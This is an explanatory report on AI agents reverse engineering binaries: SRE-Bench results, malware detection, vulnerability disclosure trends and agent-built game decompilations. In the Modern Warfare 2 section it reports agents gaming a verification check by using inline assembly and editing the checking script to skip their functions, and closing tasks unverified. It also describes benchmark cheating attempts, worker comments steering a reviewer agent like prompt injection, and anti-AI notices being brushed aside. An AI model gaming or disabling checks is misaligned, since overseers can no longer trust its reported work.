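The developers compiled each of the 16 non-firmware programs in 16 ways. Eight versions have no added protection and vary in whether the compiler optimised the code, whether function names remain, and whether outside libraries are built in. The other eight each use a different combination of protections. The three firmware programs have two versions each, which brings the total to 262 binaries (16 × 16 + 3 × 2). Each binary has six tasks, for a total of 1,572. Software grades the answers by what they do, so an agent gets no credit for a convincing explanation.

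The protections draw on 44 methods that the developers wrote themselves. Some encrypt the program in small pieces and decrypt each piece only when the processor needs it. Others detect whether someone is observing the program. An ordinary check for observation, like the arena test, ends in a yes-or-no comparison that an analyst can look for and change. The SRE-Bench protections instead calculate a decryption key from what they measure. If someone is watching, the key is wrong and the code stays unreadable, and the analyst has no single comparison to change.

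The developers also had agents look for ways to cheat on unfinished versions of the test. One agent found a hidden game behaviour by searching the program's text, which still contained the behaviour's internal name. The developers removed the name and added an automatic check for similar leaks.

### Results with public models

The developers gave eight publicly available models the same agent software and tools, including Ghidra and a debugger, with limits of 500 steps and six hours per binary. An answer counts as fully solved only if all six tasks succeed.

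| Model | Binaries graded | Fully solved | Share of graded | Share of all 262 | Average cost per binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 149 | 82.3% | 56.9% | $13.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 80 | 31.5% | 30.5% | $42.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 60 | 26.9% | 22.9% | $34.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 12.2% | $23.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 10 | 3.8% | 3.8% | $17.80 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 2 | 0.8% | 0.8% | $0.50 |
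| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 2 | 0.9% | 0.8% | $13.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0 | 0% | 0% | $26.60 |

The share of graded binaries excludes runs in which the model refused the task or exceeded the amount of text it could handle. Counting those runs as failures gives the share of all 262 binaries.

GPT-6 Astra had the most ungraded runs, including all of its runs on games and firmware. When it later attempted all the binaries, games were its weakest category, so its score of 82.3 percent is probably higher than it would have been on the full set. Even so, it fully solved 149 binaries, almost twice as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been the best model on the August page.

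Programming language mattered much less on SRE-Bench than in the function-level review by Kohli and colleagues, where a model recovered most of the C functions but almost none of the Rust ones. On SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.24 tasks out of six on C programs and 3.43 on Rust ones, and GPT-6 Astra did slightly better on Rust than on C. Language probably mattered less because an agent can work out what a Rust program does without having to write valid Rust.

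### What four attempts add

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were also tested in an unconstrained setting unavailable to customers, with cybersecurity safeguards off, no budget limit and each company's own agent software. At the highest reasoning setting, each of five models made four attempts at every binary. Pass@1 is the share of attempts that fully succeed, and Pass@4 is the share of binaries with at least one full success in four attempts.

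| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 56.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% |

GPT-6 Astra made 262 × 4 = 1,048 attempts. All four succeeded on 191 binaries, three on 33, two on 23, one on 13 and none on 2. The number of successful attempts is therefore:

```
(191 × 4) + (33 × 3) + (23 × 2) + (13 × 1) + (2 × 0) = 922
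```

Of the 1,048 attempts, 922 succeeded, so pass@1 is 88.0 percent. At least one attempt succeeded on 260 of the 262 binaries, so pass@4 is 99.2 percent.

Someone with a real binary has no grader and has to choose one of the four answers. Choosing at random would give a correct answer for 230 or 231 of the 262 binaries on average, while a perfect choice would give 260. The difference is about 30 binaries that the model can solve but a user might still get wrong. Spence and colleagues did not test any method of choosing and describe this as an open problem.

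Comparing the answers would help only in part. On 33 binaries, three of the four attempts were right, so a majority vote might work if someone could tell which answers agreed. On 23, only two were right, and on 13, only one was. Telling which answers agree may also be hard, because most of them are programs, and two correct programs can look completely different.

A user can check a recovered file by opening it to see whether it makes sense, although the file might still fail an exact-match test on a detail such as its permissions. By contrast, the hidden behaviours in the games produce no visible sign, so an agent cannot check its theory just by running the game. This may be one reason GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 68 percent of its attempts on games, compared with 94 percent on the network, compression and malware programs together. Both binaries it never solved were games.

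GPT-5.6 Sol's pass@1 also rose with more reasoning, from 5.8 percent at its medium setting to 55.8 percent at its highest. In the public test, also at the highest setting, it fully solved 31.5 percent of graded binaries. The looser limits, the absence of safeguards and the different agent software could each explain part of the gap between the two highest-setting results, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

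The comparison between companies is loose as well. The Anthropic models' scores come from runs whose instructions included an extra sentence explaining how the malware cleanup would be graded. Without that sentence, Opus 5.5 scored 76.3 percent on single attempts instead of 82.1. Employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the paper. The binaries are secret, so outsiders cannot check the results directly, but they can ask the developers to test other models on the same binaries.

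### Protection, missing names and familiar code

Protection seriously hindered most public models. Spence and colleagues compared protected binaries with unprotected ones that were otherwise compiled the same way. With protection, GPT-5.6 Sol's average fell from 4.69 tasks out of six to 2.50, Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 5.33 to 0.32, and GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 0.10. The cost of each completed task was 1.5 times as high on protected binaries as on unprotected ones for GPT-6 Astra, 3.4 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 15 times as high for Fable 5.1.

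Protection made less difference in the unconstrained test. GPT-5.6 Sol fully succeeded in 64 percent of its attempts on unprotected binaries and about 47 percent on protected ones, while Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 54 and 52 percent. These figures are not strictly comparable with the public ones, because they count only complete solutions and include easier builds among the unprotected binaries. But they suggest that the protections worked largely by using up an agent's budget. The protections' developers intended this, writing that a protection cannot stop someone with full control of a computer from getting at code its processor has to run, and can only make the work expensive.

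This result may still not apply to commercial products, because the protections tested are an early version that runs only on Linux, while commercial ones have been refined for years against human attackers. But over half of the SRE-Bench methods have no public implementation, so GPT-6 Astra could not have succeeded just by remembering how others had dealt with them.

The developers also added notices in the file, in memory and in network traffic to ask any AI system not to reverse engineer the program. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 recognised in a single step that the notices had no technical effect. In one configuration, a notice helped an agent locate the protected code. The developers switched the notices off and reported them as a failure.

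Removing function names lowered the scores of weak models far more than those of strong ones. The four weakest models lost 50 to 71 percent of their score on unprotected binaries. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 lost 10 to 15 percent, and GPT-6 Astra lost nothing. Weaker models apparently relied on names to work out what a function did. Compiler optimisation, which makes code much harder for people to follow, had almost no effect on the four strongest models.

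To find out whether familiar code would have made the test easier, Spence and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 three compression programs, each in eight unprotected versions:

- A new program of about 1,100 lines. Both models solved every version, for at most $1.60 each on average.
- The widely used compressor gzip, with about 200 lines changed. Both models again solved every version, for between $2 and $3.
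- One of SRE-Bench's own large compressors. GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven versions for about $31 each, and GPT-5.5 solved three for about $24 each.

A program can therefore be easy because it is small or because the model already knows most of it. The experiment does not measure the two effects separately, since the three programs differ in other ways, but the gzip result is a reason for caution about tests on open-source software. A model's score on SQLite may be a poor guide to how it would do on a bank's private database. Products that contain a lot of open-source code may also be easier to analyse than other products of the same size.

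### Costs and limits

The average costs in the public test include failed runs. Total spending on graded runs divided by the number of full solutions was about $16 for GPT-6 Astra, $129 for Fable 5.1 and $135 for GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost only 50 cents a run but succeeded in only two of 262 runs, so each solution cost about $65. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model, thus had the lowest cost per solution. It was also the fastest, at 18 minutes per binary compared with 88 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

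Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026) found that runs that cost more did not score higher, because the most expensive were mostly on protected programs that the agent never got into. A larger budget can still help, since agents spend more on harder binaries, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in the unconstrained test when it was set to reason for longer. Nearly every run used disassembly and decompilation, whatever the model's score, so the weaker models had the right tools but used them less effectively.

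Nobody has published times for human experts on the same binaries, so the results do not show that agents are better than people. Participants in the human study took a little over an hour on programs of about 450 lines, and most did not fully understand them. SRE-Bench's programs are more than 35 times as long, but its tasks, tools and rules differ too much from the human study's for a direct comparison.

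The small number of programs is a more basic limit. The 262 binaries are versions of only 19 programs, and within each type the programs do much the same thing in different languages. A model that is good at compression therefore does better on 64 binaries at once. Only six binaries are firmware. Spence and colleagues say that adding variety would take experts thousands more hours, because any program taken from public code could be familiar to the models.

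Commercial products can also run to hundreds of thousands or millions of lines, far more than the 16,900 in SRE-Bench. An agent could handle some of that by reading only the parts it needs, as Tulsiani did with the litter box app, but that would not be enough to reconstruct a whole program. An agent that writes a working decompressor has understood the file format, but it has not produced source code for the original compressor that anyone could maintain or move to a new machine.

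## Finding flaws and malware in software without source code, 2025 to 2026

Security analysts often work on programs whose source code they cannot get, because a company keeps it secret or criminals wrote the program. AI agents can now do part of this work. A Microsoft system from 2025 raised few false alarms but missed about three-quarters of the malware in its hardest test. AI has also helped more than double the number of software flaws recorded in a year. But the best-documented of those flaws were in open-source software, so they provide little evidence about the effect of easier decompilation.

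### How much exploited software is closed-source?

To explain why they built SRE-Bench, Spence and colleagues write that 46.5 percent of the vulnerabilities exploited in real attacks come from vendors that do not release source code. They add that more than 48 percent of the zero-days of 2025, flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was public, affected proprietary enterprise software.

Spence and colleagues credit the 46.5 percent figure to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains. The catalogue lists the vendor and product for each flaw but does not record whether the source code is public, so someone had to classify the vendors, and the paper does not explain how. The result depends heavily on how companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Google are classified, because they publish some of their code and keep the rest secret. The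 figure is best read as a rough estimate.

The second figure comes from Google's *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), which counted 90 zero-days in 2025. Of these, 43 (48 percent) affected enterprise software and appliances, a category that depends on who uses a product, not on whether its source code is public. The other 47 affected products for ordinary users, many of which are also closed-source. Microsoft accounted for 25 of the 90, according to SecurityWeek's *Google: Half of 2025's 90 Exploited Zero-Days Aimed at Enterprises*. The closed-source share could therefore be well above 48 percent, but Google did not measure it.

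About half of the enterprise zero-days affected security and networking products such as firewalls. Customers usually receive the firmware for these devices as a binary, and most cannot run the software that companies use to detect intruders. Attackers also seem to want source code. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which spies linked to China stole intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including source code that they could search for new flaws. Attackers who can decompile a product well have less need to steal its source code.

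### Recognising malware

Spence and colleagues cite an estimate of about 732,000 new malicious files a day, far more than people can analyse by hand. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes an agent that tries to do the whole analysis itself. It maps how the parts of a program connect, then uses decompilers and other tools to examine the important functions one at a time. The agent logs each conclusion with the evidence for it, and a separate tool checks the final report against that log. In one example, the agent mistook a function for a defence against debugging, and the checking tool marked the statement as unsupported.

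Microsoft published two tests. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the system flags.

| Test | Precision | Recall | Harmless files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collection of Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 files awaiting expert review | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

The second test is more informative because Microsoft's other automated tools had failed to classify any of its files, and the files were all newer than the language models' training data. The malicious drivers in the first test came from a public database, which the models may have seen. At the second test's rates, for every 1,000 malicious files, Project Ire would catch 260, miss 740, and wrongly flag about 32 harmless files. This would save analysts some work, but they could not assume that unflagged files were safe.

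The precision of 0.89 also depends on the mix of files. The published rates imply that more than half of the files in the second test were malicious. If only 100 of 10,000 files were malicious, the system would correctly flag 26 files and wrongly flag 396, assuming the same recall and false-alarm rate. It is therefore better suited to checking files that are already suspicious than to screening everything people download.

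In *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, Chawla and Prasad (2026) tested a simpler method. They decompiled each Windows program with Ghidra and asked a model whether the resulting C code was malicious. On 148 files from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 59 percent of the malware, and a version they had trained on 200 older files caught 84 percent. Of the files the trained version flagged, 94 percent were malware, but only 28 of the 148 files were harmless, and it wrongly flagged six of them.

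Length was also an obstacle. One 187-kilobyte program became about 2.5 megabytes of C, and Chawla and Prasad had to leave out many older files because they were too long for the models. Agents that read selectively avoid much of this problem.

Newer models are probably much better at this work. On SRE-Bench's malware-cleanup tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 5.72 out of six in graded runs, compared with 2.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.19 for Claude Fable 5.1. The agents knew from the start that the program was malicious, so the test does not measure false alarms.

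### Closed products, but whose source code?

A flaw in a closed-source product may have been found without analysing the binary, because the company that makes the product can read its own source. Microsoft's own teams, for example, have no need to decompile Windows. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports figures from Cisco's security researchers showing that Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June 2026, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. In May, the security company Rapid7 (2026) noted that Microsoft had credited several critical flaws to one of its own teams, and speculated that the team knew a great deal about AI-powered research on Microsoft products.

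Anthropic's Project Glasswing raises the same difficulty. Since April 2026 it has given selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, points out that Anthropic's public ledger covers only open-source projects. The ledger does not record flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

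The case most likely to involve a binary is a flaw in BeyondTrust's commercial software that an AI agent built by an outside company, Hacktron AI, found on its own. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, describes the find but does not mention whether the agent had source code. Outsiders usually don't, but the agent could have found the flaw by sending requests to a running copy of the software, without decompiling anything.

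The clearest binary-only evidence comes from a laboratory benchmark, SRE-Bench. In its firmware tasks, the agent must forge a login token and defeat the check on software updates, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged a perfect six out of six. These tasks resemble finding and exploiting flaws in a real device, but they cover only six binaries, and the benchmark excludes ordinary exploit development by design. GPT-5.6 Sol also did much worse on the public test as a whole, despite its strong record on source code, so results from open-source projects are a poor guide to what the same model can find in a binary.

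### What a security update reveals

Patch comparison means comparing a program before and after a security update to see what changed. In the shop program that charged for two boxes when a customer ordered exactly ten items, an update might change only the shipping calculation. Anyone who compares the two versions then knows which of the program's thousands of functions to read, and can see from the new code what was wrong with the old. A security fix reveals a flaw in the same way, so others can work out the weakness in the version that some customers are still running.

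Anyone can read a fix to open-source software as soon as the developers publish it. Binaries are harder to read, which has given customers of closed-source software some extra time to install a fix before attackers work out the flaw it repairs. Easier decompilation shortens that time, but it also helps defenders check that a fix works or write rules to detect attacks on machines that still lack it.

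Google suspects that attackers are already doing this. Its Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Greig quotes the group's researchers as saying it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI on patches, public descriptions and demonstration code than to look for new zero-days. In the BeyondTrust case, Google saw one group exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure and five more within seven. Google did not establish how any of these attackers had learned to exploit it.

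Other measurements show faster exploitation, but the cause is uncertain. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers flaws whose exploitation the security company VulnCheck first learned of in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. But the number exploited within a month of publication hardly changed, at about 200, and the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 percent. If attackers were routinely turning updates into attacks within days, the number exploited in the first month should have risen.

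The longer trend also began before AI models were much help. *The find-fix asymmetry*, a personal web page by xm4ch1ne (2026), collects figures from the security company Mandiant on the time between a patch and the first known attack. It fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 in 2021–22 and five in 2023. The estimate for 2025 is minus seven days, which means that attacks typically began before the patch existed. Patch comparison cannot explain those attacks. Charrier and colleagues suggest that exploitation is also faster because Chinese espionage groups have become better at sharing attack code with one another.

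No published figure isolates the effect of decompilation on the time from patch to attack. To measure it, researchers would need to compare that time for closed-source and open-source products, excluding cases where someone had already published details of the flaw. If AI-assisted patch comparison is speeding up attacks on closed-source products, the gap between the two should be shrinking.

### Flaws recorded, exploited and fixed

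By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries that year in the CVE list, the public register of software flaws, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker had counted 48,150 for the whole of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching for flaws.

Exploitation of flaws has grown more slowly than their publication. Hinton reports that published flaws rose 105 percent in a year, while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws rose 37 percent. When Microsoft's October release came out, attackers had exploited only one of the flaws in it. Garrity found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4 percent of the flaws published in that period, compared with a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023. Google's narrower count rose more steeply, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 from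 January to August 2026.

Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, in both commercial and open-source products. Flaws found with AI therefore do not seem unusually attractive to attackers so far. But many are recent, and attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the share will probably rise.

Fixing is the slowest step. Anthropic's figures for open-source software show how many findings drop out or wait at each stage:

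| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside experts | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Disclosed to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Marked fixed on 2 November 2026 | 217 |
| Confirmed as patched by 30 November 2026 | 629 |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the figures for review and for early November, and its *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives the last. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and called the result a staggering failure. That comparison is too harsh, because nobody can fix a flaw before hearing about it. The share of disclosed flaws that had been fixed rose from about 4 percent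 at the start of November to 12 percent at the end.

VulnCheck's other, stronger criticism concerns Anthropic's scanning service, which sends findings to maintainers without human review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of the service's 34 published reports and decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Volunteers have to deal with such errors. The same could happen with binaries, where an outsider's report would be even harder to check because the finder cannot point to a line of source code.

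On these numbers, AI has so far increased the discovery of flaws much more than attacks, which favours defenders if they can fix the flaws fast enough. It is much less clear that easier decompilation favours them. A better decompiler greatly helps an attacker who wants to read the latest patch but does little for the software maker, which already has the source code. The defenders who benefit are mainly outsiders, such as malware analysts, customers checking a supplier's product and independent researchers, whose legal protection varies by country. If an outsider finds a flaw in a device whose manufacturer no longer exists, publishing it warns both owners and attackers, but nobody issues a fix.

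VulnCheck's counts and Anthropic's ledger do not show what share of AI's discoveries come from decompilation, because neither separates flaws found in binaries from flaws found in source code. Adding that detail to public vulnerability records would take little effort and would make the share measurable.

### Deadlines for fixing and reporting

Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately, gives the maker time to fix it, and then publishes. Ninety days has long been a common limit. This deadline puts pressure on slow companies, but it relies on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime.

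Anthropic has changed its position on disclosure deadlines. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets deadlines of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others from January 2027, and keeps the seven-day limit for flaws already under attack. The company argues that models can help write fixes and that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, but it gives no figures. VulnCheck's count of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, which fits the argument, though some of the rise could be due to delayed record-keeping.

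Anthropic will make exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws in shared technical standards. It also promises to include a suggested patch or workaround with its reports where possible, which is easier with open-source code. Someone who has only a binary can describe the faulty behaviour and perhaps identify the function responsible, but the maker still has to find the error in its source code, correct it and test the fix on every version it supports.

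Anthropic will wait 30 days after a patch is available before it publishes full technical details, down from 45. The delay gives users time to install the patch, but it protects users of closed-source products less as patch comparison gets easier, because the update itself contains much of the withheld information.

European law sets a different kind of deadline. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. It covers most connected hardware and software sold in the EU, including products already on the market, but leaves out some that have their own rules, such as cars and medical devices. The manufacturer must:

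- send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation;
- send a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- send a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or workaround is available.

Manufacturers must send the reports to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users. They do not have to report a flaw that a researcher or an AI agent has found but nobody has exploited, so the number of recorded flaws could double without doubling the number of reports. While legislators were negotiating the law, security experts warned that a collection of reports on unfixed flaws would attract spies. The final text lets the national team delay passing on a report in exceptional cases.

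These 24- and 72-hour limits should still work reasonably well as binary analysis gets faster, because they start when a manufacturer learns of an attack, regardless of how long the analysis takes. The Act sets no fixed deadline for issuing a fix, but its wider duties, which apply from December 2027, require manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities "without delay". For a firewall maker that takes three months to test an update, the meaning of that phrase may matter more than the reporting deadlines.

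The 90-day limit fits less well, since it was partly a guess about how long a flaw would stay secret. Shortening it helps when the maker can respond quickly and its customers install updates automatically, but could do harm when they cannot. According to xm4ch1ne, organisations take roughly 48 to 76 days to fix serious flaws, and that has hardly changed in years. Garrity notes that CISA now tells US government agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. A hospital or a factory, however, may have to wait for a scheduled shutdown. A single deadline for all software will therefore be too long for some products and too short for others.

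## AI agents reconstruct, repair and preserve old software, summer to autumn 2026

Volunteers have decompiled old video games by hand for years, and many require their C code to compile to exactly the bytes that the publisher shipped. *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* explains that the volunteers' code for Super Mario 64 and The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time does this. Such projects took teams several years per game, but in 2026 agents began to do much of the same work in months.

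Matching decompilation suits agents because they can check the result without a human. An agent writes a function, compiles it with the original compiler and settings, and compares the bytes with those in the original program. If it reconstructs the arena test as `player_level > 50` instead of `player_level >= 50`, the third byte comes out as 32 instead of 31 and the check fails. The agent can then keep trying unsupervised, for hours if necessary.

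### Four agents and a 2009 shooter

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a group of enthusiasts who started without such a check. They spent three months getting agents to decompile "a popular first-person shooter", which Tom's Hardware (*Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild*) identified as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (2009). They wanted readable C++ code that behaved like the original. They also wanted to fix bugs and security flaws and make the game run on Linux, on macOS and in a web browser.

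Three worker agents decompiled functions and submitted the code, and a fourth agent coordinated and reviewed their work. The agents read the binary through IDA Pro and tracked their progress in a list with one entry per source file. Agents and people talked in a shared Discord channel, which also received an automatic message whenever a build failed.

When left alone, the agents began new functions before finishing old ones, watched builds that would have notified them anyway, and sometimes closed tasks without checking that the work was complete. The team wrote a document of goals and rules and used a timer to make the agents reread it every hour. The team also had the software condense each agent's conversation when its context was 42 percent full, instead of the usual 90, because an agent no longer needs most of the details of a finished function when it moves on to the next.

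Within a month the agents had decompiled about 80 percent of the game. The code was very readable but wrong, although the team believed it was good because the game started, showed its main menu and loaded maps. The agents had given functions the wrong inputs, misjudged the layout of data, invented some logic and removed other logic that they considered unnecessary. Their version was also orders of magnitude slower at reading settings, because it looked each one up in a table, while the original read them directly from memory.

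Heumann blames the lack of a definition of "correct". The reviewer could consult the original game, but the team had also asked for modernisation, so a difference might be an improvement. Workers often left comments justifying their changes, and the reviewer accepted these instead of checking the binary. If a worker had written that the arena should open at level 51 because the original was off by one, the reviewer might well have approved the bug. Heumann likens this to prompt injection, in which text that a model should only evaluate ends up steering it. A second agent adds little protection if it relies on the first agent's account of the work.

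### A check that the agents tried to cheat

The team put modernisation aside and built an automatic check. The check compiled each function with the original tools and compared the result with the original bytes, according to CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Code Verification* (2026).

The check had to allow for one kind of difference, in memory addresses. When a program calls a function, the instruction contains a number that depends on where that function is in memory. If the rebuilt game puts the arena test at a different address, the bytes of every call to it change even though the code is right. For these references, the check instead confirmed that both versions pointed to the same thing.

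Agents then looked for ways around the check. Some used inline assembly, which lets a programmer put processor instructions directly into C++ code. A function written that way can match perfectly without anyone having decompiled it. Others edited the checking script so that it skipped their functions. The team moved the check to a separate build system and had that system verify that nobody had altered the script.

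By October the reconstruction contained 99 percent of the game's functions, and 83 percent matched the original byte for byte, Tom's Hardware reported. Heumann had written on X that the game was fully playable. The functions that don't match may still behave correctly, since small differences in how source code is written can change the compiler's output. But nobody has shown that they do, and after the first month a playable game is weak evidence that they do. The 83 percent is a share of functions rather than lines, so the share of the code that matches could be lower if the remaining functions are long.

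These are the team's own figures. Outsiders will find them hard to check because, as PlayGround.ru's *Activision удалила материалы ИИ-декомпиляции Call of Duty* reported, Activision has had material about the project removed.

The team lost some of its logs, but Heumann estimates that the project used 600 to 700 billion tokens. He put the price at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or $200,000 to $250,000 without them. The price without subscriptions works out at roughly 30 to 40 cents per million tokens, which is low, probably because an agent resends much of the same conversation at every step and AI companies charge less for repeated text. A hobbyist can afford €1,200 to rebuild a commercial game, but hardly any could afford $200,000, so projects on this scale depend on flat-rate subscriptions that the AI companies can change at any time.

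The check took little effort compared with the month of work that came before it, and the team would have saved a lot of work by building it first. Other projects can use this check only if they have the original compiler or one that produces the same output, and CodeReport Global notes that exact matching can be slow and brittle. One alternative is to run the old and new functions in a simulator and compare their results and their use of memory. This tolerates harmless differences but covers only the inputs tested.

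### How much did people do first?

Heumann already knew the game well from working on IW4x, a fan-made version of Modern Warfare 2 with its own multiplayer service. Other projects owe even more to earlier work. TechSpot attributes many of the autumn's headlines about games such as Super Smash Bros. Melee and Halo to decompilations that volunteers had begun long before. AI mostly completed the final part of the work, where such projects used to stall.

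A year earlier, agents had been better at simple functions than at difficult ones. A progress chart for the Nintendo 64 game Snowboard Kids 2, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, shows the share of matched code rising from 20 to 25 percent between 3 September and 17 November 2025. The share then rose about 20 times as fast, reaching 45 percent by 2 December. The main change was a script that ran Claude unattended and always gave it the simplest function left. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis describes telling the model to give up after ten attempts without progress and add the function to a list of difficult ones.

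Lewis (2026) reports in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* that progress slowed sharply at 58 percent, because only hard functions remained and reordering the list would not make them easier. Lewis then looked for unmatched functions that resembled ones already decompiled, so that Claude could use the finished code as a guide. This and other changes raised the total to about 75 percent in February 2026, before progress stalled again.

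Newer models probably explain much of the difference between that stall and the completed projects of the autumn. Projects that start from nothing are a better test of what agents add. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes using Claude Code on Klonoa: Empire of Dreams, a 2001 Game Boy Advance game with unusually long functions. Starting with only the game's binary, the project matched 51 percent of it. The work also uncovered a joke that no player had found in 25 years.

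The tools contain human work too. Zion Basque, who led the experiment with 48 analysts, spent the summer of 2026 having a model write a decompiler called Kuna. Basque (2026) reports in *Kuna* that it perfectly reproduced the loops and conditions of 44.4 percent of C functions, compared with 45.7 percent for IDA Pro. The model wrote nearly every line. But Kuna is a translation of Ghidra into another programming language, and it reimplements more than 20 features that researchers had taken years to design for another decompiler, angr. The model also improved Kuna by studying functions on which IDA Pro did better.

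### Mods, file formats and bank software

Rebuilding a whole game is an extreme case of a more common job, getting one piece of software to work with another after something has changed. The litter box, the film scanner and the air purifier all needed this work, and each owner had to understand only a small part of the maker's software.

Mods, which are changes that players make to a game, often need this kind of repair. Many mods for Fallout 4 depend on a script extender, a program that hooks into the game at particular memory addresses. When the publisher, Bethesda, updated the game in April 2024, those addresses moved and the extender stopped working. The makers of Fallout: London, a mod the size of a full game, postponed its release that month and eventually built it for the older version. To repair such a mod, someone has to use patch comparison to find each function again in the new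 binary. Volunteers did this by hand in 2024. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) lists comparing builds and modifying programs among the tasks that agents can now perform.

Old files are sometimes left without a working program to read them. Crimsonland, a shooter from 2003, stores its data in custom formats, and its binary has no function names. The developer banteg worked out those formats, decompiled the game with Ghidra, and checked the decompiled code by observing the game as it ran. Banteg then rewrote the game in 46,800 lines of Python, aiming to match the original's behavior exactly. The rewrite will never compile to the same bytes as the original, so its accuracy depends on how thoroughly banteg compared the two. SRE-Bench's file compressors pose a similar problem in the laboratory.

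For businesses, the usual example is COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that many banks still depend on. A single blog post about COBOL sent IBM's share price down steeply early in 2026, according to TechSpot. A bank normally has its source code but few people who understand it, so most of this work is not decompilation. But the bank can check the new program in the same way, by running it and the old one on the same night's transactions and comparing every balance. If the old program rounds half a cent down and the new one rounds it up, the balances will differ. On most nights, the comparison would miss a mistake in a rule that applies only on 29 February.

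A company that has lost its source code has to decompile the program. In the European Union, the Top System ruling allows this to correct errors, but it doesn't clearly cover moving the program to a new computer.

### decomp.dev closes its index

Some of the volunteers who developed matching decompilation have not welcomed help from AI agents. On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev, a website that tracked their projects' progress, announced that it was "sunsetting". An amateur developer known as Encounter had created the site in 2024 and ran it alone. Each project had a progress bar, meant to keep people motivated when a fraction of a percent took real effort.

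Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* explains that Encounter disabled the site's main index and stopped accepting new projects. The site still tracks existing projects and keeps their pages and history online, though news reports described the change as a shutdown.

Encounter does not oppose AI as such. Early in 2026, models still produced code that needed a lot of human correction. This included what Encounter calls cheating, which is code that compiles to the right bytes but that no original developer would plausibly have written. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Encounter as saying that newer models can speed up the work significantly "with the right guidance, human input, and code reviews".

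The complaint is about how people use them. Some copy an unfinished open-source project, have a model complete it, and contribute little or nothing to the original. Encounter calls these copies "hostile forks". Others rush out a barely working PC version of a game that somebody else is still decompiling. YouTube channels and Reddit forums also use "decomp" to mean any PC port, although the volunteers regard decompilation mainly as research into how a game works.

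A ranking by percentage makes all this worse, because it rewards whoever uses the most tokens. Encounter concluded that the public index was doing more harm than good. To ban AI-assisted projects, Encounter would have had to decide what counts as a good decompilation and enforce that decision on hundreds of projects, and had no energy or desire to do that alone.

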